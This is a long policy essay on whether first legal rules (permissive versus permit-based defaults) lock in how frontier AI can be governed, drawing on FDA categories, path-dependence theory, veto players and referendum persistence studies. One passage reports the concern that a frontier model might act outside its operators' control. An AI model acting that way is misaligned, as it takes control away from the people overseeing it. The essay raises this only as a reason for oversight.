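# Do a technology's first legal rules lock in how frontier AI can be governed?

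## What a technology's legal starting point is, and what lock-in would mean

A technology's starting status is the legal default that already applies when it first comes into practical use. Either people may make and sell it unless a rule forbids it, or they may not do so until an authority approves. Anyone could sell a personal computer in the 1970s, while nobody in the United States could run a civil nuclear reactor without a licence. It is less clear how much the starting status matters later, including whether a country that starts out permissive can bring in permits once it wants them, whether a country that starts with permits can drop them, and how long either change takes.

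Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies released the first of these models without asking any agency for approval. If starting statuses lock in, those releases have already settled much of how frontier AI can be governed, and governments that want oversight have little time. Governments can wait for better evidence about what the models do if a starting status lasts only until somebody changes it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that early governance choices create path dependence, a process in which early events narrow the outcomes that people can reach later, and that the chance to set up a framework for AI may not last. They also acknowledge a risk in acting early, that rules written on thin evidence may turn out useless or unnecessary.

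People who disagree about AI regulation tend to share the premise that the legal starting point matters. Thayer, in *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous*, warns that a government that does nothing will have to accept whatever structure emerges by default, as happened with social media. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, wants lawmakers to hold back but also treats the starting status as decisive. Both sides rely on this premise, so it matters whether it is true.

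### The two defaults and the ground between them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies both defaults. Shampoo is permitted by default, so a company may sell a new one without asking the agency. A new medicine requires permission by default. With rare exceptions, the company must first show the agency's experts that the drug is safe and effective. Congress decides which products fall under each default, according to the FDA's consumer guide *Is It Really "FDA Approved"?*, which also describes several arrangements between the two.

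| Arrangement | What happens before the first sale | Example in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted by default | Nothing; courts and agencies act afterwards if the product does harm | Shampoo, make-up |
| Registration | The maker puts its premises on a list, and nobody judges the product | Foreign food factories that export to the US |
| Self-certification | The maker itself declares that the product meets the standard | Nearest case: food ingredients "generally recognized as safe", where telling the agency is voluntary |
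| Notification | The maker sends in safety information a set time ahead | Certain new supplement ingredients (75 days), new infant formula (90 days) |
| Clearance | The maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale | Dialysis equipment, many catheters |
| Permission required | Officials review the evidence and approve or refuse | New medicines, mechanical heart valves |

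A practical way to separate permissive arrangements from permit-based ones is to ask what happens if the agency does nothing. A new infant formula can then go on sale once the 90 days have passed, but a new medicine or catheter stays off the market. By that test, notification is permissive and clearance is permit-based. The test is a little crude, because an agency that can object in time, as the FDA can with infant formula, has much of the power that a permit would give it.

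Liability after harm applies under all of these. A court can order a company to compensate an injured customer whether or not an official reviewed the product first.

Infant formula also shows why stringency, or how much a rule requires, should be treated separately from the default. The FDA does not approve formula, but it sets nutrient requirements, inspects every factory at least once a year and tests samples, and a maker must recall formula that endangers health. Shampoo makers face far fewer requirements under what is formally the same default. Both defaults can also apply within a single product, since lipstick needs no approval but the colouring in it does.

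The permissive default has an advantage unrelated to its merits because it needs no legislation. In liberal legal systems, private people may generally do whatever the law does not forbid, so a technology that no existing statute covers starts out permitted, even if no lawmaker ever thought about it. A permit requirement needs either a new statute or an old one worded broadly enough to cover the technology.

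### "Born free" and "born in captivity"

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) asks whether inventors must get officials' approval before they put their inventions to use, which he calls "the permission question." He answers that they generally should not have to. He wants "innovation allowed" as the default, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. He calls the opposite attitude the precautionary principle, under which a product stays off the market until its developer can show that it will do no harm.

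A 2016 essay for the Federalist Society described broadcasting, cable and telephony as "born in captivity" and the internet as largely "born free". Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, defined the terms more precisely. A sector is born free if no sector-specific rules or regulators exist when it arrives, so only the common law and general consumer protection apply. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no licence to launch a new computer or program, and Thierer notes that most online services still need none.

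He classes drones and driverless cars as captive. In *When Innovation Breaks Rules*, an interview for the podcast Free Thoughts during the COVID-19 pandemic, he complained that the Federal Aviation Administration had regarded drones as aircraft. He described driverless cars as "rolling computers" that unfortunately resemble automobiles. Medical technology also belongs in this group, since his 2016 essay lists health care among the heavily regulated sectors where new products are "born captive".

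This argument contains two claims. The first is that technologies that start out free attract more invention and investment. As evidence, Thierer cites the American digital economy, which produced $3.7 trillion of gross output in 2021, but that figure doesn't show how much was due to the law rather than to cheap software or the size of the American market. The second claim is that regulators "build and freeze", as he told the podcast's hosts: they write rules for one generation of technology and expect later ones to fit. Only this second claim concerns lock-in, and his own historical examples weaken a strong version of it. Cable and wireless developed under restrictive rules, and by his account regulators could only slow them down. Uber entered a taxi trade with extensive licensing rules and changed the politics of those rules within a few years. The internet, his model of a technology that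 started out free, began under a ban on commercial use.

One of the hosts, Aaron Ross Powell, raised a more basic objection. Aviation rules exist because flying objects pose certain dangers, and a drone is a flying object, so he asked why those dangers should stop counting because the drone is new. Thierer replied that this sounds good in theory but that in practice nobody revisits the rules. He may be right about drones, but in every case of this kind, danger might explain both why a technology first required permits and why it still does, in which case the first rules did not cause the later ones.

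### Where general-purpose AI falls

In his 2025 *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, Thierer asked Congress whether AI would be "born free" or born inside a regulatory cage, and he urged a moratorium on state AI rules. The nature of the technology makes AI harder to sort into either category than a drone.

A foundation model is a computer program that a developer trains using large amounts of data and computing power, and that people then use for many different purposes. The same model can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about a rash. The term for such systems in European law is general-purpose AI. Frontier models are the most capable of them, so the group changes as new models are released. In a March 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues counted OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as frontier models, but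 newer models have since overtaken all three. According to the report, some people want officials to examine such models before release because someone might use one to help build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, or a model might act outside its operators' control. Bommasani and colleagues regard the evidence on these dangers as growing but incomplete.

Most regulators get their powers from statutes about a particular use, such as flying, treating the sick or lending money. The aviation agency had authority over drones from the start because they fly. No agency has that kind of authority over a model with no single use, so authority is divided among several. In 2023, as Thierer points out, the heads of four federal enforcement bodies, covering consumer protection, civil rights, consumer finance and discrimination at work, jointly announced that their existing powers cover automated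 systems. Each body can pursue wrongs in its own field, but none of them approves models before release. A model can also fall under both defaults at once, like the lipstick and its colouring. A company that builds a model into a high-risk medical device may need FDA approval for the device, but the underlying model doesn't need approval.

A technology that is permitted by default is therefore still subject to law. Bommasani and colleagues observe that when legislators have written nothing specific, courts apply the general law of injury, crime and contract, and agencies with broad mandates fill gaps as far as their jurisdiction allows. Their example is the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in 1988. It infected 5 to 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. A court convicted Morris under a 1986 computer-crime statute, but the weaknesses his program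 had exploited remained.

Those weaknesses are also the report's main example of path dependence. Designers built the early network for a small group of users who trusted one another, and by the time it went commercial the flaws had "effectively become locked in". This is good evidence about engineering, but separate evidence is needed on whether legal defaults harden in the same way. Replacing a protocol means changing many machines that must all keep working together, whereas a legislature can replace a statute with a vote.

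### Persistence and lock-in

A rule persists if it is still in place years later, for whatever reason. It is locked in if it is still in place because it came first, meaning that a different first rule would have led to different law today. Anyone can check persistence by reading the statutes, but lock-in is a claim about cause, which the statutes alone can't establish.

Recent writing on AI often uses "lock-in" more loosely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses it to mean the processes that make a choice difficult to reverse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, defines it more strictly as a past choice making the alternatives unavailable. Both definitions fit a rule that nobody can change, but from outside, such a rule looks the same as one that nobody wants to change.

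Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, shows how to tell lock-in from independent choices that happen to agree. New lines have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another, according to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net. The engineers' preference rules out the explanation that each railway independently judged the old gauge to be best.

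An argument for lock-in has to rule out what the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called "constant causes", which are forces that produced a rule at the start and go on producing it every year. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (Collier and Collier, 1991) lists them among the rivals to any historical explanation. Powell's objection about drones is a constant-cause argument. If a falling aircraft is as dangerous now as when Congress first regulated flight, then permits for aircraft may persist for a hundred years without any lock-in. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, add that conditions from before the turning point can also explain why a rule persists. A country with a strong tradition of state licensing may license a new technology when it first appears and keep the licence later, and the tradition would explain both.

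Any claim of lock-in contains a counterfactual about what the law would be now if it had started the other way. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, works through an example from American health policy, following the political scientist Jacob Hacker. Franklin Roosevelt won public pensions but not national health insurance. Wage controls during the Second World War then stopped employers from raising pay but not from offering benefits, so they offered health insurance. Unions and workers came to expect it, and an insurance industry grew up to serve firms instead of individuals. Page writes that most people would agree the political landscape would look different if Roosevelt had pursued health insurance. He is probably right, but general agreement about a thought experiment is weak evidence, and most counterfactuals about technology law lack even that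 agreement.

Page also makes the counterfactual more exact by distinguishing history's effect on each outcome from its effect on the long run. He describes a process in which each outcome depends on the history so far, $x_{t+1}=G_t(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to time $t$. Such a process can depend on its past at every step and still settle into the same long-run pattern wherever it began. Page warns that the available evidence often shows only that history affects individual outcomes.

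Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that a country switches its default, whichever one it has. A rule then lasts fifty years on average, which is persistent. After $t$ years, a country that began with permits is still more likely to require them than one that began without, and the gap between the two probabilities is $0.96^t$. That is 66 percentage points after ten years, 13 after fifty and less than 2 after a hundred, so the effect of the starting rule eventually almost disappears. If instead a rule becomes harder to change as it ages, and does so fast enough, the gap never closes.

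The counterfactual therefore needs a date, because rules can be locked in for a decade without being locked in for good. Better models replace the leading frontier models within months, so a decade of lock-in could matter nearly as much as permanent lock-in.

### Four questions, and what the evidence can answer

Histories of different technologies are hard to compare if each one is told in its own terms. Four questions put them on the same footing:

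1. Did the default change, from permitted to permission required or the reverse?
2. Did stringency change?
3. Did the responsible authority change?
4. What caused each change, and how long did it take?

Cigarettes show why the questions need separate answers. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Bommasani and colleagues date the first regulation of the industry to 1966, when packs had to carry a one-line warning. That requirement raised stringency slightly but did not change the default. They blame much of the delay on the companies, which knew of the harm and paid for research meant to cast doubt on it. Weak federal rules also displaced stronger state efforts, an effect known as preemption. Today the default is different, at least for new products, because a company needs marketing authorization from the FDA before it can lawfully sell one. Looking only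 at the default would miss the warning label, while a list of new rules would not show how much larger the later change was. The law also does not fully describe what is sold, since the FDA says many of the tobacco products now on the market are there illegally.

Theory can explain why a first rule might hold and under what conditions it should give way, but not how often either happens. Statistical studies of how long policies survive provide those frequencies, but they usually measure persistence. They can measure lock-in only when they compare places that were alike except for how they started. Individual case histories show the order of events and sometimes the cause of a change, but they are few and were not chosen at random. The closest evidence to a real counterfactual comes from a technology that began under opposite defaults in two places or for two groups of users, because its dangers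 are then much the same in both. The record of frontier AI is the most directly relevant but also the shortest. A default that has already changed would show that change is possible, but one that has stood for only a few years would show very little. In the calculation above, more than nine in ten rules survive their first four years even with no long-run lock-in.

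## Why first rules might persist, and what theory says can move them

A technology's initial legal status can have a lasting effect only if the rule becomes harder to change as it ages or something blocks changes that many people want. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have proposed several mechanisms that could produce either result, but each depends on conditions that may not hold for a given technology.

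### Increasing returns

The best-known mechanism for lock-in comes from the economics of competing technologies. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it, and after that no driver gains by switching alone.

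His formal model has two technologies, A and B, and buyers who arrive in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but every earlier adopter makes a technology more valuable to the next buyer, for example because engineers learn from its use. A buyer who prefers A gets $a + rn_A$ from A and $b + rn_B$ from B, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters and $r$ is what each one adds. This buyer gives up on A once

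$$n_B - n_A > \frac{a-b}{r}.$$

If A is initially worth 2 units more to such a buyer and each adopter adds 0.1, even A's natural customers choose B once its lead passes 20. The other buyers were already choosing B, so everybody chooses B from then on. This result requires $r$ to be positive. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, which makes $r$ negative. A technology that takes the lead then becomes less attractive to new buyers, and the two technologies share the market. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that lock-in can become more likely when buyers try to foresee one another's choices.

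Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that political institutions have the same features that produce increasing returns in technology: high set-up costs, learning, a benefit from doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations. For instance, under a licensing rule, an agency trains reviewers, companies learn to prepare applications, and insurers may start to ask for the licence. Companies also adapt to a permissive default, such as by setting product schedules that leave no time for official review.

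Pierson uses an urn to show why timing matters. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it could settle at any value. Drawing red first raises red's expected final share from 50% to 67%. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing red raises that share by only half a percentage point. Pierson thinks many social processes have only two possible end points, which would fit a choice between two legal defaults.

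The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that harmful lock-in should be rare, because investors who care about long-run profits will back the better option early. Pierson replies that this remedy is weak in politics, where nobody can patent a better statute or raise venture capital for it. Changing course usually hurts a politician before the next election, while the benefits come later. Legislators also deliberately make some rules hard to overturn, because they expect their opponents to hold power one day.

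This is a good explanation of why political mistakes last, but some of Pierson's evidence shows only that institutions lasted, not why. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 very large American voluntary associations, most of which had once enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above the study's threshold about a century later. They may have lasted because people still wanted what they offered.

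Increasing returns are also a weaker barrier to changing legal defaults because a government can order everyone to switch at once. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning in 1967. Pierson accepts this point, citing Britain's move to metric units, but only for cases where the main problem is coordination and switching takes little money or effort. A permit requirement for an industry that never had one could come fairly close to this. Companies would have to file an application but would keep their staff, computers and products. Increasing returns would protect the permissive default much more strongly if the new law took existing products off the market during the review.

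### Vetoes

Some rules last because changing them requires too many people to agree. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. A new law in Greece needs only the parliament's vote, while one in the United States normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president.

Suppose these three American players rate strictness on a ten-point scale. The House prefers 3, the Senate 5 and the president 7, and each accepts a new law only if it comes closer to that preference. No law from 3 to 7 can then change, because a stricter law would be further from the House's preference and a more lenient one further from the president's. Two countries with these same preferences could therefore keep very different laws, one at 3 and the other at 7, because they started there. This is lock-in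 in the full sense, even without investments, habits or lobbying.

Suppose a disaster moves the House from 3 to 6. A law at 3 is now too lenient for all three players, and they would all accept anything above 3 and below 7. A law at 7 still can't move, because the president still prefers it. The new level of the lenient law depends on who writes the proposal, since the others can only accept or refuse it. The Senate would propose 5, the House 6, and the president something just below 7. The disaster therefore removes at least half of the original gap between the two laws, and possibly almost all of it. A different kind of shock, such as a recession that moved the president from 7 to 4 instead, would allow the strict law to be loosened but leave a law at 3 in place.

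Before the disaster, the Senate's veto has no effect on which laws can change, because the Senate's position lies between those of the other two players. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". The distance between the outermost players can therefore matter more than the number of vetoes. Voting rules also matter. In the US Senate, a determined minority can make change harder by forcing a bill's supporters to find 60 votes out of 100. In Europe, the Single European Act of 1987 made change easier by letting national ministers decide by qualified majority instead of unanimity. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of new laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years.

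The ten-point example leaves out bargaining across issues. A president who badly wants a defence budget might accept a weaker safety law in return. The example also doesn't explain why an old law should be harder to change than a new one. If the three players' preferences drift over the years, they will eventually all want to move the law in the same direction, and then it can change. Vetoes could preserve the original status quo indefinitely only if the law itself influenced what the players want.

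### Groups that form around a rule

A law can do that by making people depend on it. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "a new policy creates a new politics". Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) distinguishes two ways this happens: policies give people resources and incentives, and they supply information that affects how people interpret politics. The unions and insurers that came to rely on employer health insurance after the wartime wage controls are an example of the first. In the ten-point example, a law at 3 would help some companies, which would then lobby to keep the House there.

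This fails if the beneficiaries don't notice what they have gained, can't organise, or face stronger opponents. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a study of public opinion on the 2010 Affordable Care Act, Jacobs and Mettler argue that such feedback does not always occur and that other forces sometimes offset it. Taxi owners had strong reasons to defend their licences, but Uber quickly built a rival constituency of passengers and drivers.

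*Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes AI policy as a race between officials learning what to regulate and an industry gaining the power to stop them. Officials learn about many harms only when people use the technology widely, but wide use also makes the industry richer and more influential. Callander cites cryptocurrency as a warning, because its companies became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections.

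Slowing the industry down may therefore not help, because officials would then learn more slowly too. Callander's remedies target the link between an industry's size and its influence. A legislature could give an independent agency clear authority over AI before the industry is strong, or keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy. In his account, an industry's power depends on how many voters are connected to it, where they live, its money and its public image. An industry with few employees and a poor reputation could therefore have less political power than its high share prices suggest.

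Callander offers a theoretical sketch and doesn't estimate how fast either side of the race is moving. He also mostly treats a powerful industry as an opponent of oversight, although he says early leaders may lobby for standards that favour their technology over later rivals'. They might even welcome permits. Industry power counts as lock-in only if the first rule helped produce it. If AI companies would have grown just as large under a licensing system, their influence today is what Stinchcombe called a constant cause.

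### Precedent and borrowed rules

Judges in common-law countries are supposed to follow earlier decisions, so courts are path dependent almost by design. Hathaway describes three ways this happens in *Path Dependence in the Law*. Each decision makes a similar one more likely next time, bursts of legal change still start from existing doctrine, and the order in which cases and choices arise can affect the outcome. Precedent may also hide the need for change. Judges who see nothing new in a case have less to justify, and *The Path Dependence of the Law* suggests they may then fail to notice that conditions have changed.

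The statistical evidence is more mixed than this theory suggests. Lindquist and Cross (2005), in *Empirically Testing Dworkin's Chain Novel Theory*, studied how judges on US federal appeals courts voted. Ideology had more influence in cases without a precedent, so precedent does seem to constrain judges. They then examined more than 700 decisions over thirty years about one phrase in a civil-rights statute. The influence of precedent was stable or rising at first, but it declined as decisions accumulated. Perhaps judges with hundreds of decisions to choose from can find support for either side. One phrase is a narrow test, but if rules kept hardening, the influence of precedent should have grown.

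Legislatures can also override a court's reading of a statute by passing a new statute. They can't override a constitutional ruling this way, so precedent would protect a permissive default most strongly if a court held that requiring a permit was unconstitutional. Bell adds in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that how much a rule can change depends on how many other parts of the law rely on it. By that reasoning, a permit requirement should become harder to remove once tax, insurance and liability law all refer to it.

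Old law can even determine the starting status of a new technology. Borson and Xu (2022), in *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, argue that regulators extend the frameworks they already have, so they will treat self-driving cars as cars and diagnostic software as a medical device. A general-purpose model doesn't fit so obviously into an existing framework. Its permissive start may therefore be due less to any decision about AI than to how legislatures divided up regulation decades earlier.

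### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. The dilemma named after him is that people can't predict a technology's social effects early on, and by the time they discover the bad ones, the technology is hard to control. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018).

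The early half of the dilemma is a lack of knowledge. Even a regulator with unlimited authority could choose the wrong rule if nobody knew what the technology would do once millions of people used it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* presents the later half as mainly a problem of power, because groups with an interest in the technology have formed and obstruct control. Control also becomes more disruptive. Cities have grown up around the car, so banning cars would be painful even if no company lobbied against it.

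Separating these problems makes the dilemma less hopeless. Research reduces ignorance but doesn't give an agency any authority. Legislators can create that authority before anyone knows exactly how to use it, as Callander proposes. Collingridge himself advised favoring technologies and decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong.

Governments also sometimes regulate industries that are already entrenched. Congress gave the FDA authority over new tobacco products in 2009, when the industry was rich and politically experienced and had tens of millions of addicted customers. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was by then more than half a century old, so the case supports Collingridge's view that entrenchment delays control, but it does not show that control becomes impossible.

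### Sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), tried to explain why policy can stay the same for decades and then change abruptly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Congress can pay attention to only a few subjects at a time and leaves the rest to small groups of officials, companies and committee members, who keep control as long as outsiders accept their view of the subject. Pesticides, for instance, were once seen as a triumph of science that would feed the world. When a subject's image turns bad, opponents can take the issue to a different committee, agency or court, and each success attracts more attention and more allies. Public attention later fades, which helps whatever rule is then in force to persist.

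John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is more specific about timing. It argues that major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. The three develop largely separately, and the "policy window" for joining them may be brief. A disaster can therefore move the House from 3 to 6 without changing the law, because if nobody has a bill ready, the House may drift back towards 3 before it votes. The theory explains why advocates write proposals years before anyone wants them, but it is difficult to use for prediction, since people often recognise a window only after a law has passed.

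### Gradual change

Large changes can also happen without a crisis or a repeal. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen described several gradual processes in *Beyond Continuity* (2005). In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Thelen linked each process to how strongly a rule's defenders can veto change and how much discretion officials have in interpreting or enforcing the rule.

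| Process | What happens | Example | Where they expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | Legislators add new rules and leave the old arrangement in place | The 2009 US tobacco law required authorization for new products but exempted those on sale in February 2007 | Strong vetoes, little discretion |
| Drift | The text stays the same while circumstances change its effect | The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2024 while prices rose by nearly half | Strong vetoes, much discretion |
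| Conversion | Courts or officials turn an old rule to a new use | The Supreme Court turned a Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871 into a real constraint on state officials in 1961 | Weak vetoes, much discretion |

Layering is a likely way to introduce permits in a permissively regulated industry, because exempting existing products gives some of the strongest opponents less reason to object. Conversion can happen without action by the legislature. Tsebelis expects judges and bureaucrats to have more room to make policy when the veto players can't agree, because the legislature is then unlikely to overrule them. An agency may also loosen a permit system on its own by choosing not to enforce part of it.

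Drift matters most for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. Legislators who required no permit for models that completed sentences, and have not acted since, now also require none for models that can operate other software and carry out long tasks. Drift can also make a rule stricter. A law that covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power will apply to more companies as computing gets cheaper, though better training methods may let some very capable models stay below the threshold.

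The ten-point example shows why drift can be hard to reverse. Suppose the House, Senate and president still prefer 3, 5 and 7, and a law that began at 7 has drifted down to 4 because the technology has outgrown it. The president wants to restore it to 7 and the Senate wants to tighten it to 5, but the House prefers 4 to anything stricter and refuses both. A permit system can lose most of its force this way without any vote to weaken it. If the law drifts below 3, however, even the House will want it tightened, so in theory drift can only go so far before all three agree to act.

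### How to tell lock-in from mere persistence

These theories make different predictions, most usefully about places that started with opposite rules for the same technology. If the danger alone determines the law, their laws should converge as they learn the same facts, but if the first rule is locked in, their laws should stay different.

A shared disaster is a sharper test of lock-in. With the preferences in the veto example, the lenient place tightens its law while the strict place leaves its law unchanged, and some gap may remain. Without lock-in, both places should end up at the level people now want, wherever they began. Researchers can also look for cases where the original reason for a rule has disappeared. A permit requirement would outlive the danger that justified it if it were locked in, but not if it rested on a constant cause. The best evidence would be officials or companies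 who say they would choose a different rule if they were starting again but can't get the existing one changed, like the railway engineers who disliked the gauge they had to copy.

A rule's age can be misleading evidence of lock-in. Increasing returns imply that a rule's chance of repeal falls as it gets older, but the average repeal rate also falls with age if some rules were more fragile than others from the start. Suppose half of all rules have a 10% chance of repeal each year and the other half have a 1% chance. The average rate starts at 5.5%. After twenty years, most of the fragile rules are gone and the average among the survivors is about 2.2%, although no individual rule has become harder to repeal.

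Each of these tests also needs information about what a rule does in practice. Counting only amendments would make the federal minimum wage look stable from 2009 to 2024, even though it lost nearly a third of its purchasing power.

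## Statistical studies of how long policies last

The cleanest test for lock-in would be to adopt a rule in a random half of several hundred places and check decades later where it was in force. Very close referendums are a fair substitute for this experiment. *Persistence in policy* (2023), by Zach Freitas-Groff, uses this approach to study more than 800 policies that US states have put to close referendums since 1900. When he announced the paper, Freitas-Groff gave the example of Oregon, which had an income tax, and neighbouring Washington, which did not, seemingly because of choices made nearly a century earlier.

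### What a close vote can show

Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would mix up the effect of the vote with the effect of popularity. Voters are more likely to approve a popular policy, and such a policy is also more likely to survive if it wins and to pass later if it loses.

Researchers can avoid this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares results just above and just below the threshold for passing, usually 50%. A measure with 50.2% of the vote is hardly more popular than one with 49.8%, and rain or a dull contest elsewhere on the ballot could have reversed either result, but only the first becomes law. Let $v$ be a measure's vote share minus the threshold, and let $Y$ be 1 if the policy is in force years later and 0 if it isn't. The effect of passing is the jump in the average of $Y$ at $v=0$:

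$$\tau=\lim_{v\downarrow 0}E[Y\mid v]-\lim_{v\uparrow 0}E[Y\mid v].$$

Freitas-Groff used referendums that passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. A policy's popularity changes smoothly across the threshold for passing, so it can't explain a sudden jump there in whether the policy is in force. He counted a policy as in force if some version of it was in force.

Narrowly passing, rather than narrowly failing, raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 and 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed on a later attempt within the first few years or decades, but after that the gap mostly stopped narrowing.

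A constant rate of change would not produce this pattern. With the 2% yearly chance of switching in the earlier example, the gap would shrink to 44 points after twenty years and 20 after forty, and then almost disappear. In the referendum data, one vote still affected the law generations later, which is lock-in in the strict sense, not just persistence. The 100-year figure is less certain than the 20-year one because it can include only votes held by the early 1920s.

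The two percentages also show how often the vote mattered, assuming that passing a policy never makes it less likely to be in force later. Narrow winners and narrow losers are alike apart from the result, so about 40% of all these policies would be in force after a century even if they had lost, and about 20% would not be even if they had won. The vote decided the outcome for the remaining 40%.

That assumption might be wrong, since a victory can provoke a backlash that leaves a policy worse off than a defeat would have. The last column of the table shows what the same data would imply if 5% of policies backfired this way.

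| What happens to the policy | After a narrow win | After a narrow loss | Share if none backfire | Share if 5% backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force either way | In force | In force | 40% | 35% |
| In force only if it passed | In force | Not in force | 40% | 45% |
| In force in neither case | Not in force | Not in force | 20% | 15% |
| Backfires | Not in force | In force | 0% | 5% |

The vote mattered for at least 40% of the policies. The share would be higher, for example 50%, if some votes had backfired, but Freitas-Groff found only slight signs of backlash, which suggests that the true share is not much above 40%.

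These figures reflect cases where the losing side could try again, and often did. Using a method that accounts for repeat attempts, he estimated that a successful campaign raises a policy's chance of being in force later by about 60 percentage points. This estimate assumes that passing a policy has the same effect whether it passes on the first attempt or a later one.

### Why the results last

Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence to a fall in public attention after the vote. Interest in any subject rises and falls, and a measure tends to reach the ballot when interest is unusually high. Interest then drifts back to normal, and few people care enough to reopen the question, whichever side won.

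This differs from the theory that policies last because they create their own supporters. He found no evidence that policies changed people's minds or gained support over time. If he is right, renewed attention may be enough to change a neglected rule, whereas changing a rule with powerful supporters would require defeating them. His result is probably better evidence against public attachment to policies than against the industry power that Callander describes, since a few rich companies can block a bill without changing many voters' minds.

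If inattention keeps policies in place, policies that attract attention should persist less. Freitas-Groff found that persistence was somewhat weaker for measures that had received more news coverage before the election season and for those that directly affected more people. Importance alone made no detectable difference, whether he measured it by his own five-point rating or by official forecasts of a measure's cost. Leaving out arguably obsolete policies made the effect larger, so the results don't come from trivial or dead laws that nobody bothered to repeal.

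Persistence also seems weaker where the two sides can compromise. A tax can be set at any rate, and defeated tax measures often came back in a milder form, as did failed bills in Congress. Freitas-Groff thinks that for these policies, the first result may eventually not affect whether some version passes, though it could still affect how strong that version is.

He found broadly similar persistence in legislation from Congress and in referendums outside the United States, but those samples are much smaller and follow policies for less time. Stanford's social science institute, IRISS, which gave him a dissertation fellowship, says the research implies that many policies are misaligned with social welfare. The close votes alone don't show this, because an electorate that splits almost evenly isn't badly served by either result at the time. The stronger worry is that voters' preferences change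 over the next fifty years while the law stays the same.

### Towns that tried again

How much a measure's first defeat matters depends partly on how soon its supporters try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) studied 1,640 referendums on preserving open land that 1,031 American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012. In most of them, voters decided whether to approve a bond or a tax to pay for the land.

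Towns that narrowly rejected a land preservation referendum held, on average, 0.47 more such referendums over the next five years than towns that narrowly approved one, and passed 0.28 more. Well over half of the extra referendums came within the first year. Second attempts succeeded about half the time. Roughly speaking, more than a quarter of the narrow defeats became victories within five years.

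The estimates changed by a factor of about ten when Gill and colleagues compared all winners and losers instead of only those near the threshold. They also checked whether campaigners could push results just over the threshold, which would have made the comparison unreliable, and found no suspicious cluster of narrow wins.

In towns where the proposal had lost by less than 10 points, support rose by nearly 11 points at the next attempt. Voters may have grown used to the idea, or support in the first vote may have been unusually low by chance and then returned to normal. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

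The losing towns still never caught up in funding. Most had not passed a measure five years later, and those that tried again tended to ask for less. Trying again therefore reduced the effect of the first vote but didn't remove it, much as in the state referendums, where many losers caught up early and the rest never did. Land preservation may also be unusually easy to revive, because a town can vote on a different farm the next year. The records don't show whether a second referendum concerned the same land as the first.

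### Federal programmes and statutes

US federal programmes seem much less stable. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik disputed the saying that government programmes are immortal. He said people remember Social Security and the interstate highways and forget the boring programmes that ended. He cited research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a programme has a 4 to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 60 to 66% get through their first decade intact. Patashnik called the first decade the most vulnerable period. That fits increasing returns, but it could also mean only that the most fragile programmes change or end first.

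According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, Howell and Berry examined all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Congress cut, altered or ended programmes more often after control switched parties. Programme terminations also rose sharply in the first year of the Reagan administration.

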